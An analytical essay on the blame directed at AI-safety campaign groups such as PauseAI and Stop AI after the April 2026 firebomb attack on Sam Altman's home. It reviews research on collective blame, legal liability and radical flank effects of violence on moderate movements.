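The Decoder's article on the attack preserves the order of its reporting because its editors added each update above the older text. At first nobody knew who had thrown the firebomb, and the article included Altman's suspicion that a critical magazine profile was to blame. After the arrest of Daniel Moreno-Gama, the editors described his posts on PauseAI's Discord server under a heading that called him "likely a Pause AI follower". In a second update that day, 12 April, they reported PauseAI's reply that he was not one of its activists. "Follower" can mean someone who reads a group's forum or someone who does what its leaders ask, and the evidence supported only the first meaning.

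Lozano and Oyekanmi, writing for the Associated Press, described the accused man as opposed to AI and did not use the word "doomer", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Fortune published their article with "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in the headline. An editor had added the label without adding any new fact about him. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) has much the same text under a headline about the criminal charge.

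On the same Sunday, Sriram Krishnan of the White House accused "doomers" of having helped incite the attack. In his post, quoted in Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, he told them that it was not enough to condemn the attack and call violence irrational. He was rejecting the groups' disavowals almost as soon as they appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz thought it unacceptable for anyone to attack campaigners' speech in this way, and worse for a senior official to do so. That seems right, since government agencies can take an official's accusation as a sign of whom to investigate.

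Technology investors also blamed the movement. According to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote that people who preach an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, claimed a closer tie between the accused man and PauseAI than anyone else had, calling him a "PauseAI member" who "held six community roles". PauseAI says he had no role.

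Both statements may be true. A Discord "role" is a tag attached to an account, and many servers let people choose their own, for example to show their country or interests. If his six roles were of this kind, they gave him no authority. But Tan calls them "credentialed community roles", which suggests that PauseAI had vetted him and given him a position. Tan also presents the Indianapolis shooting as a product of the same ideology, though the note left there concerned data centres. He quotes the podcaster John Sherman's remark about burning down AI laboratories as the words of the Center for AI Safety's spokesman, without mentioning that the centre parted ways with Sherman when the remark came to light.

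People can also still associate someone with a group after he has left it. In November 2025, OpenAI warned its staff about a man "from StopAI", in a message that Tan quotes. Stop AI had already expelled the man, Sam Kirchner, and its members were among the people raising the alarm. An employee who read only that message would have thought the danger came from Stop AI.

The gunfire near Altman's home on 12 April made the story seem bigger. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* counts it as a second attempt on him and attributes the violence to the movement's "followers", in the plural. OpenAI said on 13 April that the shooting had nothing to do with Altman, yet RealClearMarkets still cited it on 1 May as a sign that "the doomers" were on a slippery slope. People who blamed others for the violence made the same mistake. According to The AI Daily Brief, Roon, a pseudonymous poster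 well known in the AI industry, argued that newspapers had probably helped cause the second attack by printing Altman's address after the first.

Some of the criticism came from people much closer to the movement. Dean Ball, who used to work on AI policy at the White House, said the movement's condemnations felt like the "this is not financial advice" disclaimer on an investment tip. He thought calling opponents murderers and traitors was peculiar to this community, though Mowshowitz points out that prominent American politicians of both parties often talk similarly. The safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that activism by non-experts now does little good, because experts are already discussing the risks, and that its downsides are large because of violent outbreaks. His argument depends on activism having made violence more likely, which nobody has measured, but not on PauseAI having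 done anything wrong.

Others used the same reasoning against the industry. NonZero Newsletter replied to Krishnan and OpenAI's Chris Lehane that if people were going to assign blame, some of it should go to Silicon Valley. Platformer argued that AI companies had helped create the public's disdain for AI by saying for years that it was imminent and dangerous. This is a persuasive explanation of public feeling, but it gives no better reason to hold Altman's industry responsible for a firebomb than Krishnan gave for blaming Yudkowsky.

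The final step, in which someone with power acts on the label, hardly happened in April. Discord banned the accused man for "off-platform behavior" but took no reported action against PauseAI's server. Krishnan and Lehane made accusations, but neither announced any measure against a campaign group.

### When it is fair to blame a group

A group can deserve blame for an attack if the attacker acted on its behalf, if its leaders encouraged him, or if they knew he was dangerous and did nothing. A critic needs different evidence for each charge.

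| Ground for blame | What a critic would have to show | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | The attacker held a position, took instructions or used the group's resources | Used its public server; the group says he had no role and received no support | Joined its forum; the group says he was never a member |
| Encouragement | Leaders urged or praised violence | Moderators warned him over an ambiguous message | Told him that speaking about violence would get him banned; had removed its founders over violent remarks |
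| Ignored risk | The group knew enough to act and failed to | One warning in two years; Tan alleges that moderators deleted a complaint | One question about violence, several months earlier |
| Shared belief | Both expect AI to endanger humanity | True | True |

Only the last row is guilt by association, and by that standard Altman would be guilty too. It is also the only row for which the evidence is complete. Using a public forum is weak evidence even of influence, because a man already frightened of AI would likely look for others who were. As Mowshowitz says, nobody knows how much PauseAI's rhetoric affected the attacker and how much his existing views led him to the server.

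Tan writes that another member flagged violent rhetoric on the server and that moderators deleted the complaint instead of acting on it. The allegation deserves an answer. If it is true and the rhetoric was Moreno-Gama's, PauseAI ignored a known risk, but Tan does not say when this happened or whose rhetoric it was. He also writes that a PauseAI leader said an Anthropic researcher "deserves whatever is coming to her". Anyone who said that deserves criticism, whether or not the accused man read it, and it is fair to ask what the group did about the remark.

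### Experiments on collective blame

Psychologists use the term "collective blame" for holding all members of a group responsible for what one member did. The best evidence on how it works, and on how to reduce it, concerns Muslims and terrorism. *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Falk, 2018) began with a survey of 193 non-Muslim Americans in the weeks after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Respondents rated how responsible "Muslims in general" were for the killings on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was about 36, but answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35. People who assigned more blame were also more likely to dislike Muslims, describe them as savage or barbaric, and sign petitions against them. The survey could not show which of these attitudes caused the others.

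The researchers then randomly assigned 1,765 people to watch one of eight short videos that might reduce blame, a ninth in which a Syrian-born woman called Muslims backward and violent, or no video. Only one of the eight clearly reduced blame. In it, the Muslim American activist Linda Sarsour pointed out that people blame all Muslims for terrorist attacks but do not blame all Christians for Christian extremists. Videos showing a gentle imam and the variety of Muslim life made no reliable difference.

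The researchers then replaced the video with a questionnaire to test whether the charge of hypocrisy was what had made it effective. Participants first rated how responsible they themselves, and white Americans in general, were for three massacres by white extremists, such as Dylann Roof's murder of nine Black churchgoers in 2015. Next, they rated how responsible individual Muslims, such as a bank teller in Jordan called Ahmad, were for an attack in Brussels. Finally, they rated how responsible Muslims in general were for the attacks in Paris.

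| Test | Participants | Average blame, no treatment | After the hypocrisy video or exercise | After the hostile video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament of videos | 1,765 in ten groups | 29.8 | 20.7 | 40.1 |
| Repeat with new people | 582 in three groups | 29.9 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| Questionnaire | 593 in five groups | 35.5 | 17.8 | Not used |

The questionnaire halved the blame and made people somewhat less willing to support anti-Muslim policies or sign anti-Muslim petitions. Another group in the same experiment guessed, on average, that Muslims had committed 39% of recent terrorist attacks in Europe. Learning that the researchers' figure was under 2% did not change this group's blame scores. PauseAI's list of facts about the accused man was worth publishing for other reasons, but given this result, it may not have changed how much people blamed the organisation.

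Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020) repeated the exercise in Spain and report that it still reduced blame a month and a year later. The British Psychological Society gives the first blame scores as 16 for people who had done the exercise and about 44 for those who had not, though it describes the difference after a year as only a trend. Between the first two rounds, Muslim extremists carried out a large attack in Spain, and people who had done the exercise blamed Muslims less for that attack too. The exercise worked best on people who value consistency in themselves and others.

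The reason it works is less clear. Bruneau's explanation is that people dislike noticing their own inconsistency and change their judgement to remove it. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* offers another account, based on what philosophers call standing to blame. A person who realises that he is in no position to judge may keep his criticism to himself without changing his mind.

Nobody has tried the exercise on blame for AI campaigners, but a version for them would be easy to write. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Gary Marcus, a scientist who criticises the AI industry, said on the weekend of the attack that an investor had called for violence against him. Technology investors could be asked how responsible they are for that man, then how responsible investors in general are for him, and finally how responsible "doomers" are for Moreno-Gama. Most would presumably answer "not at all" to the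 first two questions.

The comparison with Muslims is limited, however, because most people are born into their religion, and the world's well over a billion Muslims hold widely differing views. People join PauseAI because they accept a particular message, so it is at least possible that the message contributed to an attack by someone who heard it. The experiments show how readily people extend blame to a whole group, and the charge of hypocrisy applies only to those who do this to one group and not to others. A critic who has evidence about a particular leader's conduct is criticising that leader rather than blaming the whole group.

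### What leaders' statements achieve, and what they cost

The University of Michigan's *Responding to extremist attacks* (2019) describes three experiments by Daniel Lane, Muniba Saleem and Masi Noor on what Muslim leaders say after an attack. In the experiments, 472, 333 and 397 people read news reports about attacks in Brussels, Orlando and Oslo, the last of which was invented. Each report included a Muslim leader's response, and the researchers varied whether the leader expressed empathy for the victims and whether he accepted responsibility on behalf of Muslims.

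Empathy generally made readers more satisfied with the response and more inclined to trust it. In the Brussels experiment, accepting responsibility also pleased readers, but it made them more likely to think that Muslims felt collectively guilty. Lane concluded that such statements could lead people to blame Muslims as a group. When Tan demands that the people behind extinction warnings "own what it produces", he is asking for the kind of statement that would confirm his accusation. Expressing sympathy for Altman, as PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute did, looks like the better choice. But the experiments did not compare condemnation with silence, so they don't show whether condemning an attack reduces blame at all.

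Muslim organisations have repeatedly condemned terrorism since 2001, yet people still accuse them of staying silent. In 2016, after a classmate asked why Muslims never spoke out, an American student named Heraa Hashmi compiled a 712-page list of their condemnations. A longer list would probably not have persuaded anyone who was unconvinced by that one.

The demand also affects how people see themselves. ISPU, an American institute that studies Muslim communities, describes a Muslim intellectual who felt guilty after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though he knew he had done nothing wrong. In its 2017 poll, half of American Muslims thought their leaders should condemn terrorism to reassure the public, compared with 44% of the general public. Among Muslims who went to a mosque every week, 45% wanted such statements, compared with 65% of those who went less often, according to ISPU's *Who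 Thinks Muslim Leaders Should Condemn Terrorism?*. The institute suggests that regular worshippers may be surer of their identity, but says there could be more practical reasons.

AI campaigners have suffered much less. Nobody attacks strangers in the street for looking like members of PauseAI, and campaigners, unlike members of an ethnic group, can leave the group they are associated with. But they lose a similar amount of time to questions about the violence. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she had been going "back and forth" between her lobbying in Washington and questions about the attack. A week of such questions leaves the director of a small organisation little time for other work. A group could limit this by publishing one full statement, adding to it only when new facts emerge, and referring everyone who asks to it.

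### The Heartland billboard

Linking a movement to a murderer can also hurt whoever makes the link. On 3 May 2012, the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on an electronic billboard beside a motorway near Chicago, with the text "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland planned to follow it with billboards of Charles Manson and Fidel Castro. It said in its press release that the most prominent advocates of global warming were "murderers, tyrants, and madmen".

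Heartland took the billboard down within about a day, but by then some of its allies were furious. Speakers withdrew from its next conference, and several companies, including the drinks maker Diageo and the insurer State Farm, stopped funding it. The staff in its Washington office who worked on insurance left to found a separate think tank. A campaign group that opposed Heartland and had urged donors to leave estimated the loss at $825,000, or about a third of what Heartland had expected to raise from companies that year. However, an earlier leak of Heartland's internal documents had already driven some donors away.

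Heartland's billboard failed because the association was obviously absurd. Kaczynski belonged to no climate group, and insurers, who pay for storm damage, did not want customers to think they shared Heartland's view of climate science. The critics of April 2026 had a more plausible association, because the suspect had posted on PauseAI's server and, if the writings are his, feared extinction. None of these critics is known to have lost a donor over it. Heartland's experience therefore gives AI campaigners little reason to expect that unfair accusations will hurt the critics who make them.

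### The legal limit

The US Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* weighs against Andreessen's claim of legal responsibility. In 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to win desegregation and jobs. The boycott was mostly peaceful, but some people fired shots into the homes of customers who broke it. Charles Evers, a local leader of the civil rights organisation NAACP, told a crowd that if they went into the stores, "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge ordered the NAACP and many of the boycotters to pay them about $1.25 million for seven years of lost business.

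The justices threw out the award. They held that a court cannot make someone pay merely because he "belonged to a group, some members of which committed acts of violence". It must find that the group itself had unlawful aims and that he specifically intended to further them. People who commit violence are liable for the damage it does, but not for losses that a lawful boycott causes. Evers's speech was protected because no violence followed soon after it, and the NAACP was not liable because nobody had shown that it authorised or approved the violence. A prompt disavowal therefore has some legal value as evidence that a group did not approve.

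PauseAI could not owe Altman damages simply because the accused man used its server or agreed with its views. Stop AI is slightly more exposed to lawsuits because its protesters block doors, which is unlawful. A company could sue those protesters for what the blockade cost, but that would not make them liable for a firebomb thrown by someone else.

The protection does not always spare an organiser a long lawsuit. After an unknown person injured a police officer at a 2016 protest in Louisiana, the officer sued the organiser, DeRay Mckesson, for negligence, arguing that he should have foreseen the violence when he led the crowd onto a road. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2024. A trial judge then ruled for Mckesson, but by that time he had spent years defending himself. The legal costs of such a case could bankrupt a small campaign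 group even if it won.

The government can also act against a group without proving it liable. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. He directed the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams of federal and local investigators led by the FBI, to investigate networks that foment political violence and the people who fund them. He told the Treasury to trace their money and the tax authorities to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence "directly or indirectly". The memorandum also describes "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" as among the beliefs that commonly lie behind such violence.

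The list does not mention AI, and a memorandum can't override the First Amendment. American law also doesn't allow the government to ban a domestic group as terrorist, as it can a foreign one. But *Claiborne Hardware* limits what a court may order at the end of a case, and an investigation harms a group well before then. The group has to hire lawyers and hand over records, and its donors may give elsewhere. The word "foment" is close to Krishnan's "helped incite", and an official who took his post literally could see the memorandum as a reason to examine groups that warn of extinction. The safest reading is that the memorandum covers only people who pay for or organise crimes, and Congress could usefully say so.

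Companies have more freedom than the government to monitor activists, because the First Amendment does not bind them. In September 2026, Cybernews reported on Anthropic's monitoring of activists. AI companies have good reason to look out for danger after the threats against their staff and the alarm over Kirchner, and Stop AI itself had wanted their security teams to know about him. The objection is to watching people for their beliefs. Searching public posts for threats against named employees targets conduct, but keeping files on everyone who attends a lawful rally treats attendance as a sign of danger, and some people will stay away. Companies could avoid much of the suspicion by publishing what they collect, how long they keep it and when they pass it to the police.

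### The movement's standing since April

Blame does not appear to have badly damaged the movement. By early December 2026, polls, donations, protests and elections showed no collapse. Elmore had predicted this, telling Goldman that as people learned more about AI they would find it "not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush".

Most polls measure opinion of AI, not of the people who campaign against it. A week after the attack, Fortune (2026) cited an NBC News survey in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, and attributed the public's hostility to warnings about jobs, electricity bills and harm to children. Another Fortune article (2026) also contrasted the talk of "doomers" with this much broader discontent. Voters can dislike both Altman and the people who chain themselves to his doors, so even if the negative share has risen since, the campaigners may be no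 more popular than before.

Even a survey about the right question would probably miss a modest effect. Suppose the attack cut public support for a pause from about 50% to 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a pollster would need about 9,800 people in each of two surveys (2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02²). Most national polls have one or two thousand respondents.

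Turnout is no more informative. Nearly 200 people marched to Anthropic's offices in March, and more than 100 gathered there on the day its shares began trading in November. The two crowds are hard to compare, because organisers had called the second for a different reason and police were making arrests. Membership would be a better measure, especially for PauseAI, whose leaders da Rui and Fournes argue that a public movement makes governments more likely to succeed in controlling AI (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). Donations would be better still, because donors decide in private and with their own money, but American nonprofits that follow the calendar year do not have to file their 2026 accounts until May 2027.

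The attack does not seem to have made AI safety impossible to campaign on. The most encouraging evidence for the movement comes from the November 2026 midterm elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well, that the AI industry's groups had done badly, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

The attack may still have done harm. Suppose support for strict AI laws stood at 50% in April, would have reached 60% by November without the attack, and actually reached 57%. Campaigners would have celebrated the seven-point gain without noticing the three points they had lost. Much else happened in those seven months to turn voters against AI companies, and Transformer itself thought the issue of AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. One party also won the election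 by wide margins, so a campaign group could look successful because it had backed candidates who would have won anyway.

The groups that did well in the November elections were not the ones critics had blamed in April. An election committee that runs advertisements about children and chatbots was unlikely to be harmed by the attacker's account on another group's Discord server. PauseAI and Stop AI were the most likely to suffer. Election results would not show whether they lost volunteers or whether congressional aides stopped answering their emails.

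## How violence changes support for a movement's moderate groups

After an attack, PauseAI could lose volunteers and meetings in Congress. It could also look more reasonable by comparison, because its own protests are peaceful. Sociologists have studied both possibilities for about forty years. They call the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands its radical flank, and the gain or loss it brings to moderate groups a radical flank effect. They have found gains, losses and no change. Most of their evidence comes from blockades, vandalism, riots and armed rebellions, and very little from attacks on a particular person.

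### Contrast and association

Whether a group counts as radical depends on who is judging it and what they compare it with. The sociologist Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicalism by how far outside audiences see a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. An AI company whose doors Stop AI blocks sees it as the radical flank of PauseAI, but Stop AI is moderate compared with a man accused of throwing a firebomb.

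A radical flank helps moderates when people contrast the two groups, and harms them when people associate the two. Someone who used to think a march on Anthropic's offices was rather extreme may find it tame after reading about a firebombing, and feel that the marchers are much like himself. Or he may conclude that everyone who talks about extinction is dangerous. Some people will react each way, and because the two reactions partly cancel out, an average shows only the net effect.

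The effect of contrast with radicals depends heavily on whether observers can tell the groups apart. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) expect moderates to gain more support if they publicly distance themselves from the radicals. They expect the gain to shrink, and perhaps become a loss, if opponents persuade the public that the groups are the same. The severity of the act and the audience probably matter too.

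### Donors and voters in the 1960s

The American civil rights movement shows how much the audience matters. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), Haines tracked donations to seven civil rights organisations from the 1950s to 1970. When some of these groups took up the language of Black Power in the later 1960s and riots broke out in dozens of cities, white donors gave less to the militant groups and considerably more to moderate ones such as the National Urban League.

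Donations measure support better than stated opinions do, because donors give up money. But Haines could not check how much moderate groups would have received in the 1960s if there had been no militants. Foundations might have given more anyway once Congress had passed the civil rights laws. The causation could also run the other way, since a group that is losing the competition for money and attention may turn radical to get noticed. Donors also knew exactly which groups they were funding. The NAACP, for example, was more than fifty years old, and its donors did not think their money was going to rioters.

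White voters in the same years seem to have moved in the opposite direction. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties by their distance from Black-led protests and found that those near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of violence, he used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, because rain kept people indoors and so reduced rioting in some places for reasons unrelated to their politics. He estimated that the riots moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

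That range is wide, and neighbouring counties share their weather, so he had fewer independent comparisons than counties. He also measured votes for a party, not support for any civil rights group. Still, his result is compatible with Haines's. A foundation that fears riots may pay moderates to offer an alternative, while a voter with the same fear chooses a candidate who promises order. PauseAI needs both donors and voters, because it depends on donations and wants a law passed.

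In May 2016, a riot broke out in Barcelona after police evicted squatters from a former bank. At the time, interviewers were partway through a survey that asked about 15-M, an overwhelmingly peaceful movement that had filled Spanish squares in 2011 to protest against austerity. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza reported in 2019 that support for 15-M was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riot than among those interviewed before it. Support fell among weak supporters, opponents and people with no firm view, but hardly changed among committed supporters.

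This is some of the best evidence of guilt by association, since the riot was a real event and the timing of people's interviews did not depend on it. But the evidence covers only a short period, and support may have recovered once the riot left the news. The interviewers also asked about the movement as a whole, so the figure does not show whether its more moderate groups lost as much support as the rest.

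### Experiments with invented groups

Simpson and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to isolate the effect. In the larger one, 1,656 Americans read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Half read that its activists held marches and teach-ins, and the other half read that they damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a peaceful second group, Global Warming Warning. On a 100-point scale, support for the peaceful group averaged 69.3 when the other group was peaceful and 73.2 when it was violent. Willingness to sign its petition or attend its events rose from 48.9 to 53.1.

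An experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people gave a similar result. Support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale when another group had blocked roads, thrown blood and entrails over delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocated violence against farmers. Support for the radicals fell by about a point.

The gain in each experiment was about 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far answers typically spread around their average). If one person were picked at random from each half of the climate experiment, the one who had read about stone-throwing would be the stronger supporter of the peaceful group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if reading about it made no difference.

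The researchers also varied the first group's demands. Some participants read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years, others that it wanted to end their use within one year. This made no difference to support for the moderates, so the contrast came from the first group's tactics rather than its demands.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour contrast. Participants met two groups with different names, one straight after the other, and no politician or journalist told them that the groups were working together. The researchers also found slight evidence of association, because the stone-throwing had a negative effect on support after they controlled for how popular participants thought the moderates were with other people.

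*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that came closer to violence against people. The researchers told 485 people in Britain about an invented university that was cutting back on sustainable food. A group called PlanetVeg protested peacefully. A second group, SuperGreens, was also peaceful in one version of the story. In another, it harassed people who would not sign its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 in the peaceful version and 4.12 in the violent one. This gain of half a standard deviation is more than three times the gain Simpson and colleagues found.

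The other experiment, with 455 Americans, was about fracking. The violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. This time support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could easily be chance. The main effect was on support for the violent group, which was 1.91 when it appeared beside a peaceful group and 2.70 beside another violent group. The peaceful group gained support only among people already sympathetic to environmental causes.

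Dasch and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the two groups in the fracking story had once been a single group and had split over tactics, while the catering story gave them no shared past. If so, a common origin makes contrast weaker. But this explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in country, cause and type of violence.

The large gain in the catering experiment has not been replicated so far. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated two versions of the experiment with 127 Americans and found a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations. With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.3 to a gain of about 0.4. That range casts doubt on the original gain of 0.5 but includes the 0.14 found by Simpson and colleagues. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would have required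 about 1,600 participants.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment by a French team with far more participants, a representative sample of 8,001 people. They read about a march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, damage to infrastructure or no protest. The more extreme the action, the more support fell for the group responsible, for joining the climate movement and for policies such as a carbon tax. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise. If the researchers divided people evenly, each of the five conditions had about 1,600, enough to detect an effect as small as the American one. That positive effect may therefore depend on the country or on how the story introduces the groups.

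A moderate group's response to radicals also affects its support. *They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, in which a moderate climate group gained from the presence of radicals only when it distanced itself from their actions instead of endorsing them. People then saw it as less radical and identified with it more. This is the best experimental support for disavowals, but the experiment compared them with endorsement. No AI safety organisation was tempted to endorse a firebombing, so a fairer test of PauseAI's statement would compare it with saying nothing.

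All these experiments are limited because participants read about invented events, in which nobody they had heard of got hurt, and answered within minutes. A real attack stays in the news for days, with photographs and a named victim, and most people hear about the peaceful groups much later, if at all. Simpson and colleagues thought that if people heard about the moderates long after the radicals, they might associate the two groups instead of contrasting them.

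### A real blockade

In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed the gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, for most of a week. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 people just before and just after the protests. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth, an older group that works within the law.

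The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth's goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this rise, which it equates to 2.02 million extra supporters, as evidence of a radical flank effect. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in that interpretation. A United Nations climate conference took place in the same fortnight and could have made any environmental group more popular.

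The blockade might explain about a third of the rise in average support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the researchers' scale, and each extra point of awareness went with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, out of a total rise of 0.06. This estimate assumes that awareness caused the support, but people who follow climate news closely might have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and fonder of Friends of the Earth. People who learned more about Just Stop Oil did not become more favourable to climate policies.

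Other studies of disruptive protest have mostly found that it reduces support for the protesters but not for the rest of their movement. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave 1,698 people in Germany a report of a climate protest that either took place in a park or blocked the road beside it. Approval of the protest was 8.0 on an 11-point scale when it was in the park and 5.9 when it blocked the road, but support for the demands and feelings about the more moderate group Fridays for Future did not differ. The participants were volunteers, and were more male and left-wing than the German population. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint also turned people against the activists without reducing support for the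 wider movement.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) suggests more damage. Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six of its experiments and for the movement's central cause in five. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, so climate protest may do less damage than other protest because many people have already made up their minds about it.

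### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Campaigners who say that research favours nonviolence are usually citing *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). In it, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Peaceful campaigns attracted far more participants, and large crowds can persuade soldiers and officials to stop obeying a regime.

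Critics argue, however, that the gap between 53% and 26% partly reflects the governments that movements face, not only their tactics. People are more likely to take up arms where the government shoots demonstrators, and such governments are hard to defeat by any method.

A 2015 study by Chenoweth and Kurt Schock comes closer to this question. It compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns by whether an armed group was fighting for similar aims at the same time. The armed groups made no clear difference to success overall. But campaigns with an armed flank drew fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants failed more often, so Chenoweth and Schock concluded that violence may do indirect harm. The causation could again run the other way, if poor turnout drives frustrated members to take up arms.

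Later findings are mixed. Dasch and colleagues cite two studies in which campaigns with a radical flank made more progress. One of them, by Elizabeth Tompkins, also linked radical flanks to more repression, including of moderates. Repression may matter more to AI campaigners than public opinion does, given the 2025 presidential memorandum on political violence.

Little else from these campaigns applies to PauseAI, which is trying to persuade legislators in countries with elections and courts. It does not want to bring down a government, so it would not benefit from an army changing sides. The finding about participation is the most relevant, because a small group notices the loss of even a few volunteers.

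### The evidence by type of act

| Type of act | Main evidence | Effect on moderate groups | Effect on the wider movement or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Ostarek and colleagues; Joly and colleagues; the French experiment | Small gain in Britain; no change in Germany or France | No clear change in Britain or Germany; loss in France |
| Property damage | Simpson and colleagues, with stones thrown at cars; the French experiment | Small gain in the United States; none in France | No change in the United States; loss in France |
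| Riot | Muñoz and Anduiza; Wasow; the fracking experiment of Dasch and colleagues | No reliable gain, except among sympathisers | Loss of about 12 points in Spain; votes for the opposing party in the United States |
| Armed group | Chenoweth and Schock | No clear direct effect; fewer participants | Possibly a lower chance of success |
| Attack on a person | The catering experiment of Dasch and colleagues; Kane | Large gain, then none when repeated | No usable evidence |

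The last row is the relevant one after April 2026, but its only evidence is a study using one invented story and a small attempt to replicate it. In that story, a guard is hurt when a student demonstration gets out of hand, which is very different from a man allegedly crossing the country to kill someone in his home. The vandalised house in the fracking experiment resembles the setting of the April attack, but readers had no reason to think that anyone had tried to kill the mayor.

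Joly and colleagues cite experiments in which reports of bombings and terrorism reduced support for the groups responsible. These results do not show whether such violence also changes support for a peaceful group with the same fears, which is what PauseAI needs to know.

The effects of milder acts are not a safe guide to the effect of an attempted murder either. In France the losses grew as the acts became more extreme, and if that pattern continues, an attempted murder would do the most harm. But moderates might instead gain from an act so shocking that nobody could confuse it with peaceful protest. The flanks in the table were also all groups, whereas police arrested one man in April. People may attribute a lone attacker's behaviour to his own psychology and not judge anyone else by it.

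### A literature review and a reply

A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who had reviewed the research a few months earlier was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, 40% confident that they backfire and 90% confident that peaceful protests do work. If a protest cannot both work and backfire, these figures imply a 20% chance that violent protests work and a 40% chance that they make little difference. Violent protests would then be twice as likely to set a cause back as to advance it.

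The commenter's review covered protests but not uprisings, and the commenter thought the attack on Altman's home was much more like a protest. That comparison is debatable, because protesters gather in public to make a demand, while whoever threw the firebomb came before dawn. The attack was certainly not an uprising, but research on crowds may not apply to it either, so the 40% is less certain than it looks.

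One critic objected that studying how people judge groups labelled violent is a flawed method because it ignores second-order effects. A violent organisation that succeeds can frighten people out of calling it violent, or turn their anger against its opponents, so the study will miss such groups. This is a reasonable warning about militias and revolutionary parties, but it has little bearing on AI safety. The attacker had no organisation that could intimidate the press, and newspapers around the world called the attack violent the same day.

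The reply also raised publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others. "Nobody wants to write the 'violent protests work' paper," the commenter wrote, adding that no reviewer would want to approve it. Several papers of roughly that kind have been published. Haines found benefits for moderates, as did Simpson and colleagues, and Dasch and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which conservatives living near both peaceful and violent protests were more favourable to Black Lives Matter's policy goals.

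Journals may well prefer striking results, in either direction, to findings of no effect. Kane's failed replication appeared on a website for sharing statistical code, where few people would see it. If other experiments that found no effect remain unpublished, the true effects of violence, good or bad, are probably smaller than the published ones.

A review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), summarised in University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, reaches a conclusion similar to the commenter's. They searched systematically for studies of radical flank effects and found both positive and negative effects, with "no change" the exception. They judged that a negative effect "seems more likely" when violence is involved. According to the university's summary, radicals can help moderates even if people don't like them, as long as people understand their concerns and don't think they have crossed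 a moral boundary, for example by using violence against people. Almost everyone would think that trying to burn a man's house with his family asleep inside crossed that boundary.

### A small movement whose groups look alike

Friends of the Earth has campaigned in Britain since 1971, and half the people in the surveys already supported its goals. When respondents learned about Just Stop Oil, they could compare it with a group they already knew. Most people had never heard of PauseAI when reporters linked it to the April attack, so they had no earlier impression of the group to contrast with the attacker.

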